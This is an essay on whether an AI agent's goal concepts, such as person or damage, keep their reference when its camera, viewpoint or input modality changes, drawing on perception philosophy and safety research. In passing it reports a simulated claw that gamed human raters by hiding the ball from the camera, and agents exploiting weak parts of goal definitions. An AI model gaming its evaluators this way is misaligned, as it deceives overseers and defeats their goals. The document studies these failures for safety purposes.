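# Whether an AI agent's goal concepts keep their reference when its viewpoint, sensors or input modality change

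## What it means for a goal's concept to keep its reference

An AI agent that acts in the world usually has goals and constraints about things in it, such as delivering a parcel without injuring anyone or damaging the goods. These depend on concepts such as person, injury and damage, which are the agent's goal concepts. The reference of a goal concept is the set of things in the world that it picks out. A rule against injuring people protects them only as long as the agent's concept of a person refers to people.

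The agent must infer whether a person is present from the pixel values, sound samples or words it receives. When someone moves the camera or replaces it with a different type, the same person produces a different signal, and a computation that used to give the right answer may stop doing so, even if nobody has changed the agent's goals.

Psychologists have long studied how people and animals perceive objects as stable while the signals reaching their senses change. Machine-learning researchers study a related problem, in which trained models fail on data unlike their training data. For safety, it also matters whether an agent's goals still apply to the right things once its input has changed.

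### A delivery robot with a new camera

In this invented example, a company runs a delivery robot on a site where people work. The robot carries goods between buildings and must not injure people or damage goods. It sees through a colour camera. After a year, the company extends the robot's hours into the night and replaces the colour camera with a thermal one. A converter turns the thermal readings into ordinary image files so that the old software can read them. The robot's goals stay the same.

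The new images are thermal, so they encode temperature instead of the colour and texture that colour images show (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026, *ThermEval*). A person in a dark yard now stands out because skin is warmer than the night air. A red "fragile" label on a carton nearly vanishes because the ink and the cardboard are the same temperature.

The camera swap is one kind of input shift, a change in how the same world reaches the agent. In a viewpoint shift, the position or angle of the sensor changes. If the company moves the camera from a mast to the bumper, a worker who used to appear as a head and shoulders from above now appears as a pair of legs. In a sensor shift, the measuring device changes, as when thermal replaces colour. In a modality shift, the content arrives as a different kind of input, such as text, image, video, audio or touch. For example, a dispatcher might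 send the robot a text message that someone is lying behind the blue container, which the robot previously had to see for itself. Researchers often call thermal imaging a modality too, but the swap counts here as a sensor shift because the robot's software still receives an image.

In all of these cases the world and the meaning of the concept stay fixed. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) calls a change in the measuring system, such as a different hospital scanner, "measurement shift", and distinguishes it from cases where the concept itself changes. In the image collection Office-31, for instance, "desk chair" means quite different things in the two sets of pictures that a model has to adapt between. Better perception would not settle which meaning is right.

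### The signal and the thing

Psychologists distinguish the proximal input, the signal at the sensor, from the distal property, the property of the object that causes the signal. Cohen's *Perceptual Constancy* gives the example of two telephone poles, one a metre away and the other a hundred metres away. Their images on the retina differ enormously in size, yet in an ordinary sense the poles look equally tall. The signal depends on both the object and the viewing conditions, so it can change while the object stays the same. Perceptual constancy is the capacity to represent a property as the same while the proximal input varies. Animals have this capacity to a degree that engineers would like to reproduce.

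Constancy allows some aspects of a response to change. Cohen notes that a viewer who sees a half-shaded coffee cup as uniform in colour can still see where the shadow falls. Likewise, the robot may register that its images have become thermal, as long as this does not change whether it detects a person.

In *Structure Constancy*, Green distinguishes a weak form of constancy, which attributes the same property under each condition, from a strong form, which also represents that the property is shared or retained. The weak form is enough for braking, because the system only has to recognize a person as a person in either image. A robot that switches cameras while following one particular injured worker needs something closer to the strong form, because it has to treat the warm shape now in view as the worker it was already following.

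### From the world to the goal

The path from the world to the robot's behaviour has several steps. The world is in some state s, which includes where people and cartons are. A sensor g turns that state into a signal, g(s). An encoder f, usually the larger part of a neural network, turns the signal into a representation, a pattern of internal activity. A concept readout c turns the representation into an answer, such as the probability that a person stands in the robot's path. The goal then uses that answer to rank possible actions:

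s → g(s) → f(g(s)) → c(f(g(s))) → goal → action

The goal is applied at the end of this chain, never directly to s. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how PlaNet, a robot-control program, estimates the current state from its observations, predicts where various sequences of actions would lead, and scores the predicted states with a learned reward model. The reward model scores only internal states, so if a new camera corrupts the state estimate, the planner works as before but plans for a situation that does not exist.

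Work on this subject often involves two types of model. A vision-language model, trained on images and text from the web, takes images and text as input and answers in text. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes it as a vision-language model adapted to output actions. Formally, it is a policy π(A | o), where the observation o combines the camera images, the instruction and sensor readings of the robot's joints and gripper, and A is a short sequence of future actions.

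A tester can ask a vision-language model whether there is a person in the picture and treat the reply as the readout c. Many vision-language-action models turn images into movements without giving such a reply. Their encoder, readout and goal are all inside one network, so the tester has to infer c from the movements or from internal activity. Other designs produce text that the tester can read. Some write a subtask before each movement, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from October and November 2026, control robot arms by planning the task and writing code. Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some vision-language-action models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. A high score in a fixed test scene is therefore weak evidence that a model's concepts will keep their reference when the scene changes.

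### The condition for stability

Let C(s) be the truth about the world, for instance whether there really is a person in the robot's path in state s. Let g₁ be the colour camera and g₂ the thermal one. The concept keeps its reference through the swap if

c(f(g₁(s))) = c(f(g₂(s))) = C(s)

for every state s in which both sensors carry the needed information. Where the readout is a probability, "equal" has to mean "close enough", within a tolerance that the tester sets. If engineers retrain the encoder for the new camera, the retrained version takes the place of f on the thermal side and the condition is otherwise the same.

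Eastwood and colleagues state a very similar aim for encoders, that the features from the new measuring system should match those from the old for any underlying scene. Their aim is stricter in one respect, because the features themselves must match, while the condition above requires only matching answers. But it leaves out C(s) and uses the old features as the standard, which is reasonable only if the model was right to begin with.

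The proviso about information can be defined using the sensor model in *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (Tiwari, Sakcak and colleagues, 2022). The model treats a sensor as a mapping from states to observations, which usually sends many states to the same observation. A contact switch, for example, sorts all possible states into two groups, touching and not touching. On this model, a sensor carries the information needed for C in state s if every state that would give the same reading as s has the same value of C.

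Where that fails, training cannot help. Suppose two states s and s′ give the same thermal reading but differ in C. Then f and c receive the same input in both states and must return the same answers, so one of the answers is wrong. The robot has this problem with its "fragile" labels. The thermal camera may carry everything needed to find a person in the yard but nothing about which carton holds glass, so one swap can leave the constraint on persons intact while leaving the robot unable to apply the constraint on goods.

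Under the proviso, errors in such states don't count against the concept, but the robot may still be unsafe in them. It needs a sensible policy for what it cannot perceive, such as slowing down, asking, or looking from somewhere else. Taking another look can add to the information a sensor provides. In *Sensor-Conditioned Representation Learning via Scene-Relevant Observation Quotients*, Jiao, Ho and Peng (2026), who work mainly on radar, treat two scenes as equivalent only if they yield the same distribution of measurements under every setting the sensor can use, after correction for nuisances such as receiver drift. They also name two encoder errors. A "false distinction" separates two observations of the same scene because of a nuisance, and a "false merge" gives the same representation to scenes that the sensor can tell apart. For a goal concept, a false merge is worse, because a readout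 can learn to ignore a needless distinction but cannot recover a difference that the encoder has discarded.

The robot's answers from the two cameras must be correct as well as consistent. A readout that always answers "no person" is consistent across sensors but wrong whenever someone is present. Shrivastava and colleagues found similar behaviour when they tested 25 vision-language models on thermal images. Some ignored the image and gave a stock answer, such as 37°C for the temperature of a body part. One model often answered 11 when it could not work out how many people were in view. Consistent errors can also be less obvious. If the robot's training pictures showed only people standing up, it may mistake a worker lying on the ground for cargo in both the colour and thermal images, even though both show the worker clearly.

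Comparing inputs catches errors that depend on a single view. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which human raters rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, so that the raters thought it was grasping the ball. A second camera at the side would have shown that it wasn't, but a second camera wouldn't help with the worker on the ground. For that case, a tester needs to know C(s) independently, for example by staging the scene. Someone must also have decided what C is. This is already hard for "damage", and the definition can fail completely in an ontological crisis, when the agent's basic model of the world changes.

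### Four ways to fail

The simplest failure is missed recognition, in which something the concept should refer to does not activate it. For example, when three workers stand close together at night, their heat outlines merge, and the robot registers one person and steers around that one into the other two. Shrivastava and colleagues found this pattern when they asked models to count people in thermal images. The models counted almost perfectly when people were few or well apart, and did worst in crowds or where heat signatures overlapped. On one set of road scenes, extra training on thermal data cut Qwen-VL 2.5's average error from 3.55 people to 1.85, close to the 1.73 of human annotators. The test used only thermal images, so it does not show how much of the error comes from the change of camera.

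Other results suggest that the change can be harmless. In *Thermo-VL* (2026), a closely related version of the same model answered 83.0 per cent of questions correctly from colour images and 86.3 per cent from thermal ones. Each kind of image had its own subset of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it counts against any general claim that ordinary models cannot interpret infrared images.

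In shifted reference, the concept comes to pick out something else. If the robot switches to thermal images, its concept of a person might respond to warm upright shapes. The robot would then keep its distance from a heating pipe but brush past a worker in an insulated freezer suit, whose surface is as cold as the wall. This failure is harder to notice than a missed recognition because the concept still fires regularly and with confidence. The concept may also have had the wrong reference before the camera changed. Eastwood and colleagues describe a set of synthetic training images in which the class "person" contained only two figures, so models learned the peculiarities of those two. Similarly, if everyone on the robot's site wears an orange vest, its concept may have been "orange vest" from the start, without causing any errors while the robot used its colour camera.

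A third possibility is that recognition works but does not activate the goal, a failure called "goal not triggered". The robot receives the dispatcher's message and can correctly answer that a person is lying behind the blue container, but it still drives its usual route behind the container. During training, braking always followed the sight of a person and was never linked to a sentence about one.

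With changed weighting, the robot still recognises everything relevant and all its goals still respond, but their relative weights have changed. Using the colour camera, the robot would wait for a worker to clear the aisle, even if that made its delivery late. Using the thermal camera, it registers the same worker and deadline but squeezes past the worker to deliver on time.

### When a failure amounts to value drift

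Value drift here means a change in what an agent in effect pursues or protects, caused by a change of input rather than by retraining. It includes shifted reference, a goal that is not triggered, and changed weighting. A scattered missed recognition does not count, because the robot still protects persons and is only mistaken about one of them. But if the robot systematically misses everyone who is lying down or everyone in a freezer suit, it no longer protects those people, which is value drift in effect even though its stated goal is unchanged. The border between a systematic miss and a shifted reference is not sharp.

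Ngo and colleagues similarly distinguish between a policy that acts incompetently in a new situation and one that competently pursues the wrong goal. Their example of the second is an agent that learned to collect keys to open boxes, and kept collecting them even when there were far more keys than boxes. They point out that improving such a policy's predictions can make matters worse, because it then plans more effectively towards the wrong goal. Likewise, a better route planner would make a robot with a shifted concept more effective at protecting the heating pipes.

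A recognition error can have the same effect on behaviour as a changed goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot can either wait, for a delay penalty of 120, or drive on, which injures any person in its path. It assigns an injury a penalty of 1,000. With the colour camera it puts the probability of a person in the aisle at 0.5, so driving on has an expected penalty of 500, and it waits. With the thermal camera the probability for the same scene falls to 0.05, the expected penalty falls to 50, and it drives on. A second robot still puts the probability at 0.5 with the thermal camera, but now assigns an injury a penalty of only 100. Its expected penalty is also 50, so it drives on too. The choice depends on the product of probability and penalty, so an observer who sees only the behaviour in this aisle cannot tell whether a robot has become worse at recognising workers or now gives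 less weight to injuring them.

The worker is in the same danger either way, but the two cases need different repairs, and a second source of information can distinguish them. If the dispatcher tells both robots that someone is in the aisle, and both accept it as certain, the expected loss from driving on rises to 1,000 for the first robot, which now waits. For the second it rises to 100, still below 120, so it drives on. The test works only if each robot links the dispatcher's words to the same concept as the camera image, which is the same stability condition applied between text and vision.

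## Deciding what the concept should refer to

The stability condition compares the robot's answers with C(s), the truth about whether a person is in the way or an object is damaged. Testing it requires a definition of C that allows the detector to be wrong. If "person" meant whatever reliably sets off the detector, heating pipes that reliably set it off would count as people. The definition also has to refer to people in the yard, because a definition in terms of images becomes useless when the company changes the camera.

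### Why a state refers to a person and not to an image

When a worker steps in front of the robot, the activity in its network follows the image on the camera chip at least as reliably as it follows the worker. What makes the activity represent the worker rather than the image? Philosophers call this the distality problem, and their standard example is a toad. Garson (2019), in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, describes T5(2) cells in the toad's midbrain, which fire when a worm goes by. Natural selection favoured the circuit because it responds to worms, but it does so by responding to worm-shaped images on the retina, so selection favoured that response too. A theory that equates what a state represents with its biological function therefore seems to imply both that the cells represent the worm and that they represent the image.

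For the robot, the two readings agree on every picture the colour camera took, so accuracy on those pictures can't distinguish them. They disagree once the robot switches to the thermal camera. A detector that then reports nothing when someone is in view has made a mistake if the concept was "person", but not if it was "person-shaped patch in a colour image", because there are no colour images any more.

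Garson separates this from the "vertical" problem, which concerns the property that a state attributes to its object. Even if the toad's state is about the worm, it might represent the worm as a small elongated moving thing, as food or as a worm. The robot whose concept was "orange vest" from the start has the vertical problem. A vest is a real object in the yard, so the concept refers to something at the right distance, but it is the wrong thing.

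The philosopher Karen Neander solves the distality problem by distinguishing means from ends, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. Selection favoured the toad's response to retinal images because it was a means of responding to prey, and not the other way round, so the toad's state is about the prey. The same reasoning applies easily to machines because the company's purpose is on record. It wanted software that classifies pixels in order to find people, so the concept should refer to people. This purpose doesn't establish whether the trained network has such a concept.

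### Many signals, one response

Fred Dretske's 1986 essay *Misrepresentation* instead considers how many routes lead to the same internal state. Dretske concedes that if an organism has only one way of detecting a thing, there is no principled ground for saying that its internal state represents the thing rather than the signal. But suppose a kangaroo rat can detect rattlesnakes by sight or by sound, and either is enough to produce the state R. R is no more about the image than about the rattle, so the snake is the only non-arbitrary choice for what R represents.

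An obvious reply is that R might be about "snake image or snake rattle". Dretske answers that some animals learn new cues. If the rat can learn to recognise the snake by smell, and later by other cues, no finite list of signals gives the content of R over time, but every signal on the growing list indicates the snake.

By this standard, a robot with one camera and a fixed detector is in the worst position, and a robot that can learn of a worker through a camera, a microphone or a message is in a better one. But extra channels help only if they all track what the concept should refer to. A camera and a microphone both respond to forklifts, so if every audible person in the training data was driving one, the two channels may both track forklifts rather than people.

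In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge holds that a sensory state represents the world if and only if a perceptual constancy mechanism produces it. On this view, constancy separates objective representation from mere sensitivity to stimulation. *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* (Adams and Maher, 2017) explains the claim with the example of a square table. As a viewer walks round the table, its retinal image changes shape, and tables of different shapes could have produced each image. The visual system still represents a single square table because it favours likely causes over unlikely ones, and a table is unlikely to change shape as someone walks round it. The system makes errors in abnormal conditions, when the real cause is an unlikely one.

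A detector trained to find people also favours causes that were likely in its training pictures, and a new camera puts it in abnormal conditions. An engineer who follows Burge would therefore list the conditions the detector relies on, such as daylight or a camera at mast height, and treat any change in them as a reason to test again.

Burge also distinguishes accuracy from usefulness, since a quick, inaccurate sense can serve an animal better than a slow, accurate one. A company therefore can't conclude from a good safety record alone that its robot has a concept of people. A robot that stops for anything warm may go a year without hurting anyone and still have no concept that separates people from warm pipes.

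Peter Schulte combines constancy with biological function. *Perceptual representations* (2015) uses this combination to defend functional theories against Burge, and *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018) applies it to the distality problem. The example is again the toad, whose T5(2) cells respond to an object one centimetre high both when it is far off and its retinal image is 2 degrees, and when it is very close and the image is 32 degrees. No single retinal pattern normally causes the response, so the remaining candidate for what it represents is the object. Schulte adds two conditions. The content must be the most natural, meaning least disjunctive, of the state's normal causes, which excludes long lists such as "this pattern or that pattern". If several causes remain, the content must be the most immediate of them. Suppose that certain insects turn red when they eat potassium, and that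 toads evolved to catch the red ones because toads need potassium. Under Schulte's conditions, the toad's state represents red, because red is the more immediate cause.

Garson objects to all three parts. Constancy is only one way of mapping many signals to one response, and it usually operates within a single sense. Schulte supports it with the argument Dretske gave for the general case, which does not justify the restriction to constancy. The naturalness condition is ad hoc because it stipulates that lists do not count. The immediacy condition concerns the vertical question of which property the toad attributes to the insect, so it does not belong in a solution to the distality problem. Garson recommends keeping Dretske's account.

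Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms fail and that the Dretskean alternative has two problems of its own, an empirical one and one about changing response functions. Both problems have counterparts in machines. Whether a system can recruit new cues without limit is an empirical question, and most deployed detectors cannot. A system that can do so changes what it responds to as it learns, so the process that ties R to the snake on Dretske's account could also shift the reference of "person" towards "orange vest". Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, similarly argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to secure the possibility of misrepresentation. If every cue the system picks up counts as part of its function, it is hard to say when it has picked up a wrong one.

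Garson's side of the dispute about scope is more useful here, because an agent that receives text as well as pictures needs a concept that spans modalities. Size or colour constancy does not help with a dispatcher's message. But an engineer should not let the agent's own learning decide which new cues count as evidence of a person. Someone has to check each cue against people whose presence is known independently.

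### Why constancy is not enough

A detector can give a constant answer under changing conditions by tracking a feature of its input instead of the object. Balthazar shows this in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* with an example about colour. Surface A reflects all the light that falls on it, and surface B reflects half. Under light of intensity 6, the eye receives 6 from A and 3 from B. When the intensity falls to 3, the eye receives 3 and 1.5. A visual system that responds to absolute brightness would see A turn grey. A system that follows the rule "the brightest region is white" sees A as white both times, which is colour constancy. Yet this system has tracked a feature of the incoming light, that one region is the brightest, and this feature was present every time it got the answer right. Its constancy therefore doesn't single out the surface as what it detects. If A now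 receives light of intensity 3 and B receives 9, the eye gets 3 and 4.5, and the system sees the half-reflecting surface as white.

Suppose the robot's software rescales every thermal image and has in effect learned that the warmest large region is a person. It finds people correctly on both freezing and mild nights, although the raw readings differ, so a tester may conclude that the concept is robust. But on a summer afternoon, the sunlit asphalt is warmer than skin, and the robot brakes for the road and ignores the worker. Testing across many conditions reveals this error only if the background is warmer than the person in some of them.

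Balthazar considers a species that has a capacity for constancy but evolved where the lighting never changed. Because one signal always accompanied the object, the species' history gives no reason to choose the object over the signal as the referent. The same is true of an AI agent whose training data all came from one camera, even if its architecture could in principle cope with several.

Adams and Maher reject Burge's claim that constancy is sufficient for representation. Constancy mechanisms err in regular ways. Size constancy, for example, tends to yield a compromise between an object's real size and the size of its image. The mechanism cannot detect or correct these errors, and Adams and Maher compare it to a window that should be shut but that somebody else has to shut. On their view, a state represents something in its own right only as part of a system that can change its behaviour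 in response to its errors. They suggest that vervet monkeys may form such a system, since there is some evidence that adults punish infants for false alarm calls and reward correct ones.

This is a demanding view of perception, and Burge's defenders need not accept it, but it is a sound design requirement. Like the window, a detector with frozen parameters cannot correct its own errors. The system that can correct them includes the workers who report a near miss, the person who reads the report and the engineer who retrains the model. If the company stops collecting reports, the detector will keep giving answers, but its errors will go uncorrected.

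### Fixing the reference of "person" in practice

The most common method is to label examples, for instance by having annotators mark the people in pictures. Annotators can mark only what they can make out, so the label comes to mean "person visible to an annotator in this kind of image". A worker behind a thin tarpaulin who is faintly visible in infrared but invisible in colour goes unmarked in the colour image. Labelling the scene instead of the image avoids this problem. If someone records where each worker stood, the same label applies to the colour image, the thermal image and the sound recording, so the three form matched inputs.

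Physical measurements work better as evidence of whether a person is present than as the definition of a person. The company could define a person more precisely as something with a surface near skin temperature and a mass above 30 kilograms, or as the wearer of a radio tag. These criteria are repeatable, but each ties the concept to an instrument again. Someone in the freezer suit would fail the temperature test, a small child would fail the mass test, and a radio receiver would detect a tag even if nobody were wearing it.

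A definition by causal role starts from the reason for having the concept. The robot must not hit people because it could injure them, so "person" should refer to the human beings its movements could hurt, whatever their posture, clothing or lighting. This includes someone lying under the vehicle, as the pedestrian was in the 2023 Cruise accident in San Francisco. Some theories of content work in a similar way. Ruth Millikan's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, looks to the condition under which the behaviour that a state controls has normally succeeded. The philosopher Nicholas Shea asks which conditions play a causal role in explaining why the behaviour became established, and sets aside those that merely correlate with the state. According to the encyclopedia, Shea allows functions that come from design as well as from selection or learning, so the test can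 apply to an artefact. Braking for a worker prevents an injury but braking for a poster of one does not, so the definition excludes posters without mentioning pixels.

Critics of Millikan's theory have shown two problems with this approach. First, catching a fly helps a frog only if the fly carries no infection and no crow is standing by, so on Millikan's theory the frog's perception seems to represent those conditions too. Likewise, braking for a worker helps only if the ground isn't icy, but "worker on dry ground" is plainly the wrong concept. Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu, an invented species, shows the second problem. The kimu like the sight of red, so they climb a hill each morning to see it, and this happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, their inner state means that there are no predators about. But if someone plants a red flag among the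 predators, the kimu will walk up to it. Similarly, a robot that avoids workers only because it avoids the yellow floor markings they stand behind would approach them once somebody repainted the floor. Causal role is therefore a poor guide to what a detector has learned, though it is still a good way to specify what the concept should refer to.

Records of real injuries connect the concept to its purpose without relying on a camera. A hospital record establishes that a person was harmed. But such records are few and arrive late. They omit near misses and over-represent the sites and hours where robots already worked. A company that has had no accidents has no such records to use.

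These methods serve different purposes, and it is a mistake to use only the easiest one. A reasonable division is to define the concept by its causal role, train on labels attached to scenes, use measurements as evidence, and review injury records for people whom the definition or the labels left out.

### The crash in Tempe

One such record is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It describes a collision in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself along a lit, dry road at 45 miles per hour. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

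The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Its classification changed several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no past movement, although she was walking steadily across the road. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded what its braking system could handle, and the design ruled out emergency braking and relied on the human operator instead. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour, and she died.

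The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The classification failure is still relevant here because the sensors had not been changed and had detected the pedestrian in good time.

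The system's definition of a crossing pedestrian included context, so the concept was in effect something like "person on foot near a crosswalk". The NTSB found that the crossing broke Arizona law, and a crosswalk does affect who has right of way, but it doesn't affect who can be injured. If people seldom cross at a place, the detector may properly assign a lower probability that an unclear shape there is a person about to cross, but the place should not affect whether someone who is there counts as one. In the notation used above, the detector's estimate may depend on location, but C(s) must not.

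The system also lost her past positions, which is a separate defect. It lacked what Green calls strong constancy, because it did not represent the thing it now classified as a bicycle as the same thing it had classified as a vehicle. A tracker can keep an object's history when the label changes, since the object's movement doesn't depend on its label. For the same reason, an engineer can provide protection that doesn't depend on the label. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving without fully replacing them. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of safety, and that restoring those functions after the crash reduced the risk.

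### Why damage is harder

Whether a person is in the yard depends on the yard's current state, but damage is a relation between an earlier state s₀ and a later state s₁. A photograph of a carton with a crushed corner does not show whether the robot crushed it or it arrived that way. The truth condition is therefore C(s₀, s₁), and the robot needs a memory or record of s₀ to apply it. This makes damage especially sensitive to a sensor swap. If the company changes cameras in the middle of a delivery, the robot must compare a colour image of the carton from before the change with a thermal image from after it. A person detector can use the new image alone.

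Even with a perfect record of both states, the robot needs to know which comparison defines damage. Milk left in the yard for a day loses freshness, but it would have lost some in the warehouse too. If damage means any change for the worse since loading, ordinary ageing counts as damage. If it means that the milk is worse than it would have been under proper handling, the robot needs a model of proper handling. Courts and insurers deal with such questions case by case, but a program needs a rule in advance.

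Whether a change makes an object worse depends on what the object is for. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry links an artefact's function to what its designers made it to do, and notes that a thing can have a function it can no longer perform. This makes malfunction possible, and much of what people mean by damage is the loss of an ability that a thing is supposed to have. A hairline crack in a bearing may be serious but invisible, while a long scratch on a steel crate may be obvious but harmless. Appearance is therefore an unreliable guide to damage, and a model trained on pictures labelled "damaged" is likely to learn to recognise dents and scratches rather than loss of function.

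Functions also form chains. A carton absorbs knocks to protect the glasses inside, and the glasses need protecting so that the customer can use them. If the carton arrives crushed with every glass intact, it has done its job, and whether the robot has damaged the goods depends on which function in the chain the sender cares about. Philosophers have the same difficulty identifying the single function of a biological trait that natural selection favoured for a series of effects.

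Whether a physical change counts as damage depends partly on ownership and permission, which a camera cannot detect. Breaking up a pallet is damage if the warehouse plans to reuse it, but useful work if the warehouse has sold it for firewood. The physical change is the same, so the robot has to learn which case it is in from an order, a contract or a person. The concept of damage must therefore combine vision with text from the beginning.

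Injury lies in between. It too is a change over time, and consent can matter, as it does when a nurse gives an injection. But human bodies have much the same functions everywhere, and medicine has standard ways to record their loss. No common standard covers everything a delivery robot might carry. For goods, replacing the single concept with several narrower rules is more practical. The company could limit impacts that the robot's accelerometer can measure, require a functional check on arrival for listed goods, and forbid the robot to alter any item unless the item's owner instructs it to. These rules would still miss some cases, but a tester can check whether the robot follows each one.

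### When a new sensor reveals a distinction

In the cases so far, the definition settled the answer, though the robot might fail to find it. A new sensor can also raise a question that the definition never settled. Suppose the thermal camera shows that a carton of chilled food has warmed by six degrees during delivery. The carton looks perfect, and with the colour camera the robot would have counted it as undamaged. Better perception can't establish whether it was damaged all along, because nobody had decided whether "damage" covers a change of temperature.

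de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies a more general form of this problem. An agent has an ontology, a model of what states the world can be in, and a utility function that assigns a value to each state. When the agent replaces the model with a better one, the utility function may no longer apply. For example, an agent schooled in classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. In its new quantum model, atoms may not appear as basic objects at all. De Blanc considers defining the goal purely in terms of the agent's inputs, which never go out of date, and finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about the world and any input signal is only a proxy. This is the distality problem from the designer's side.

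De Blanc proposes translating the agent's old utility function into its new model. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one and U the utility function on O₀. The agent looks for a map φ from states of O₁ to probability distributions over states of O₀, then values each new state at the expected value of U under the distribution φ assigns to it. To find φ, the agent searches for the pair of maps, one in each direction, that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions about how actions change the state and what the sensors will read.

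De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and divided the middle square of the five almost equally between the two middle squares of the four, with weights of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated goal gives the right-hand end a value of 1 and every other square 0, as common sense would suggest.

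The goal happened to be on a square that the new model left whole. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would have given the new second square a value of 1 and the new middle square a value of 0.503. That 0.503 reflects how well the two models fit together, not what anyone wanted for the middle square. Similarly, a translation procedure will return a number for the warmed carton, and that number may look like an answer even though it doesn't reflect what anyone wanted for the carton.

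The method also assumes that the agent's sensors stay the same, since it compares predictions about the same set of readings. De Blanc leaves replaced sensors as an open problem. The method could be extended by running the old and new cameras together for a while and using the matched views of each scene to connect the two models. That could show which new states correspond to which old ones, but it would not resolve the split cases.

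Stuart Armstrong calls such changes model splintering. *Technical model refinement formalism* defines a model as a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. Splintering occurs when moving to a new model with new features leaves a goal stated in the old features without a definite meaning. This differs from an ordinary failure on unfamiliar data. If the company feeds thermal images to unchanged software, the robot keeps the same features but may misapply them. If engineers retrain the software and it acquires a feature for temperature, "damage" may no longer have a definite meaning.

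Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, treats the ability to handle these transitions as central to AI alignment. Value generalisation is the skill of extending goals correctly to situations that neither the agent nor its designers have met. Armstrong doubts that anyone can define "human" or "suffering" for all possible futures, and adds that a capable agent will tend to exploit the weakest parts of a definition, because an unintended way of satisfying it is often the easiest. A longer definition would still have gaps, but in different places. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. If it is right, there may be fewer gaps than this argument suggests.

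A reply under *Value generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities* expresses confidence that, given a good theory and algorithm, researchers could test and partly prove that an AI generalises human values at least as well as any human would. This is plausible when people agree on the answer once they see the case, as with the worker in the freezer suit. It is much less clear for the warmed carton, because a food company and a furniture company would give different answers, each correct for its own goods. Armstrong's earlier work on splintering makes the same distinction. An AI that is confused about a case people find clear needs more feedback, but feedback alone will not settle a case on which people themselves are undecided.

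An engineer therefore needs a definition that covers the ordinary cases, a list of decisions about the odd ones, and a person with the authority to add to the list. The robot needs a way to recognise an odd case that is not yet on the list. Until that person decides, the robot can be cautious. With the warmed carton, it can report the temperature and ask the sender before handing over the food.

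## How animals and people recognise the same object through changing input

Once the company has decided what "person" covers, the robot still has to recognise people through a signal that varies with distance, light, viewpoint and sensor. Animals recognise objects through changing signals well enough to survive, and psychologists have measured how they do it. Their methods all need information beyond the raw signal, such as a second measurement, past experience of the object, or feedback from the animal's own movements. An engineer shouldn't expect a machine without such information to recognise objects as consistently.

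### Size

Suppose a person of height S stands at distance D, and an eye looks level at the middle of the body. Lines from the eye to the head and the feet enclose the visual angle θ. The line of sight divides this figure into two right-angled triangles, each with a side of length D along the line of sight and a side of length S/2 opposite an angle of θ/2. So tan(θ/2) = (S/2)/D, which gives

S = 2D tan(θ/2)

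A person 1.8 m tall subtends about 10.3 degrees at 10 m and about 5.2 degrees at 20 m. The angle gives only the ratio of height to distance, so a visual system needs another source of information about distance to recover the height. Any proportional error in the distance produces the same proportional error in the height. If the person is 20 m away but the system takes the distance to be 10 m, it calculates a height of 2 × 10 × tan(2.6°), or about 0.9 m, which is half the true height.

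*Determinants of Apparent Visual Size with Distance Variant* (Holway and Boring, 1941) tested how people judge size when they lose information about distance. Five observers, including Holway and Boring, sat at the junction of two dark corridors. A projector threw a disc of light onto a screen in one corridor, between 10 and 120 feet away. The disc was larger at greater distances, so that it always subtended one degree. On a second screen, 10 feet away, an experimenter adjusted another disc until the observer judged the two equal in size. An observer who perceived real size would judge the first disc equal to one about 2 inches wide when it was at 10 feet and about 25 inches wide when it was at 120 feet, while an observer who went by the image on the retina would match it to a 2-inch disc at every distance.

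Holway and Boring expressed the results as slopes, with 1 for perfect size constancy and 0 for matching by visual angle. The slope was 1.09 with both eyes open and 0.98 with one eye. It fell to 0.44 when observers looked with one eye through a hole 1.8 mm wide. Adding a long black cloth tunnel, which hid most of the reflections in the corridor, lowered it to 0.22, though only two observers were tested this way. Through the tunnel, these observers matched a disc about 21 inches wide, 100 feet away, to one of 6 or 7 inches. Holway and Boring suspected that a fault in the set-up had pushed the first slope above 1. Correcting for it changes the four slopes to 0.93, 0.81, 0.30 and 0.08.

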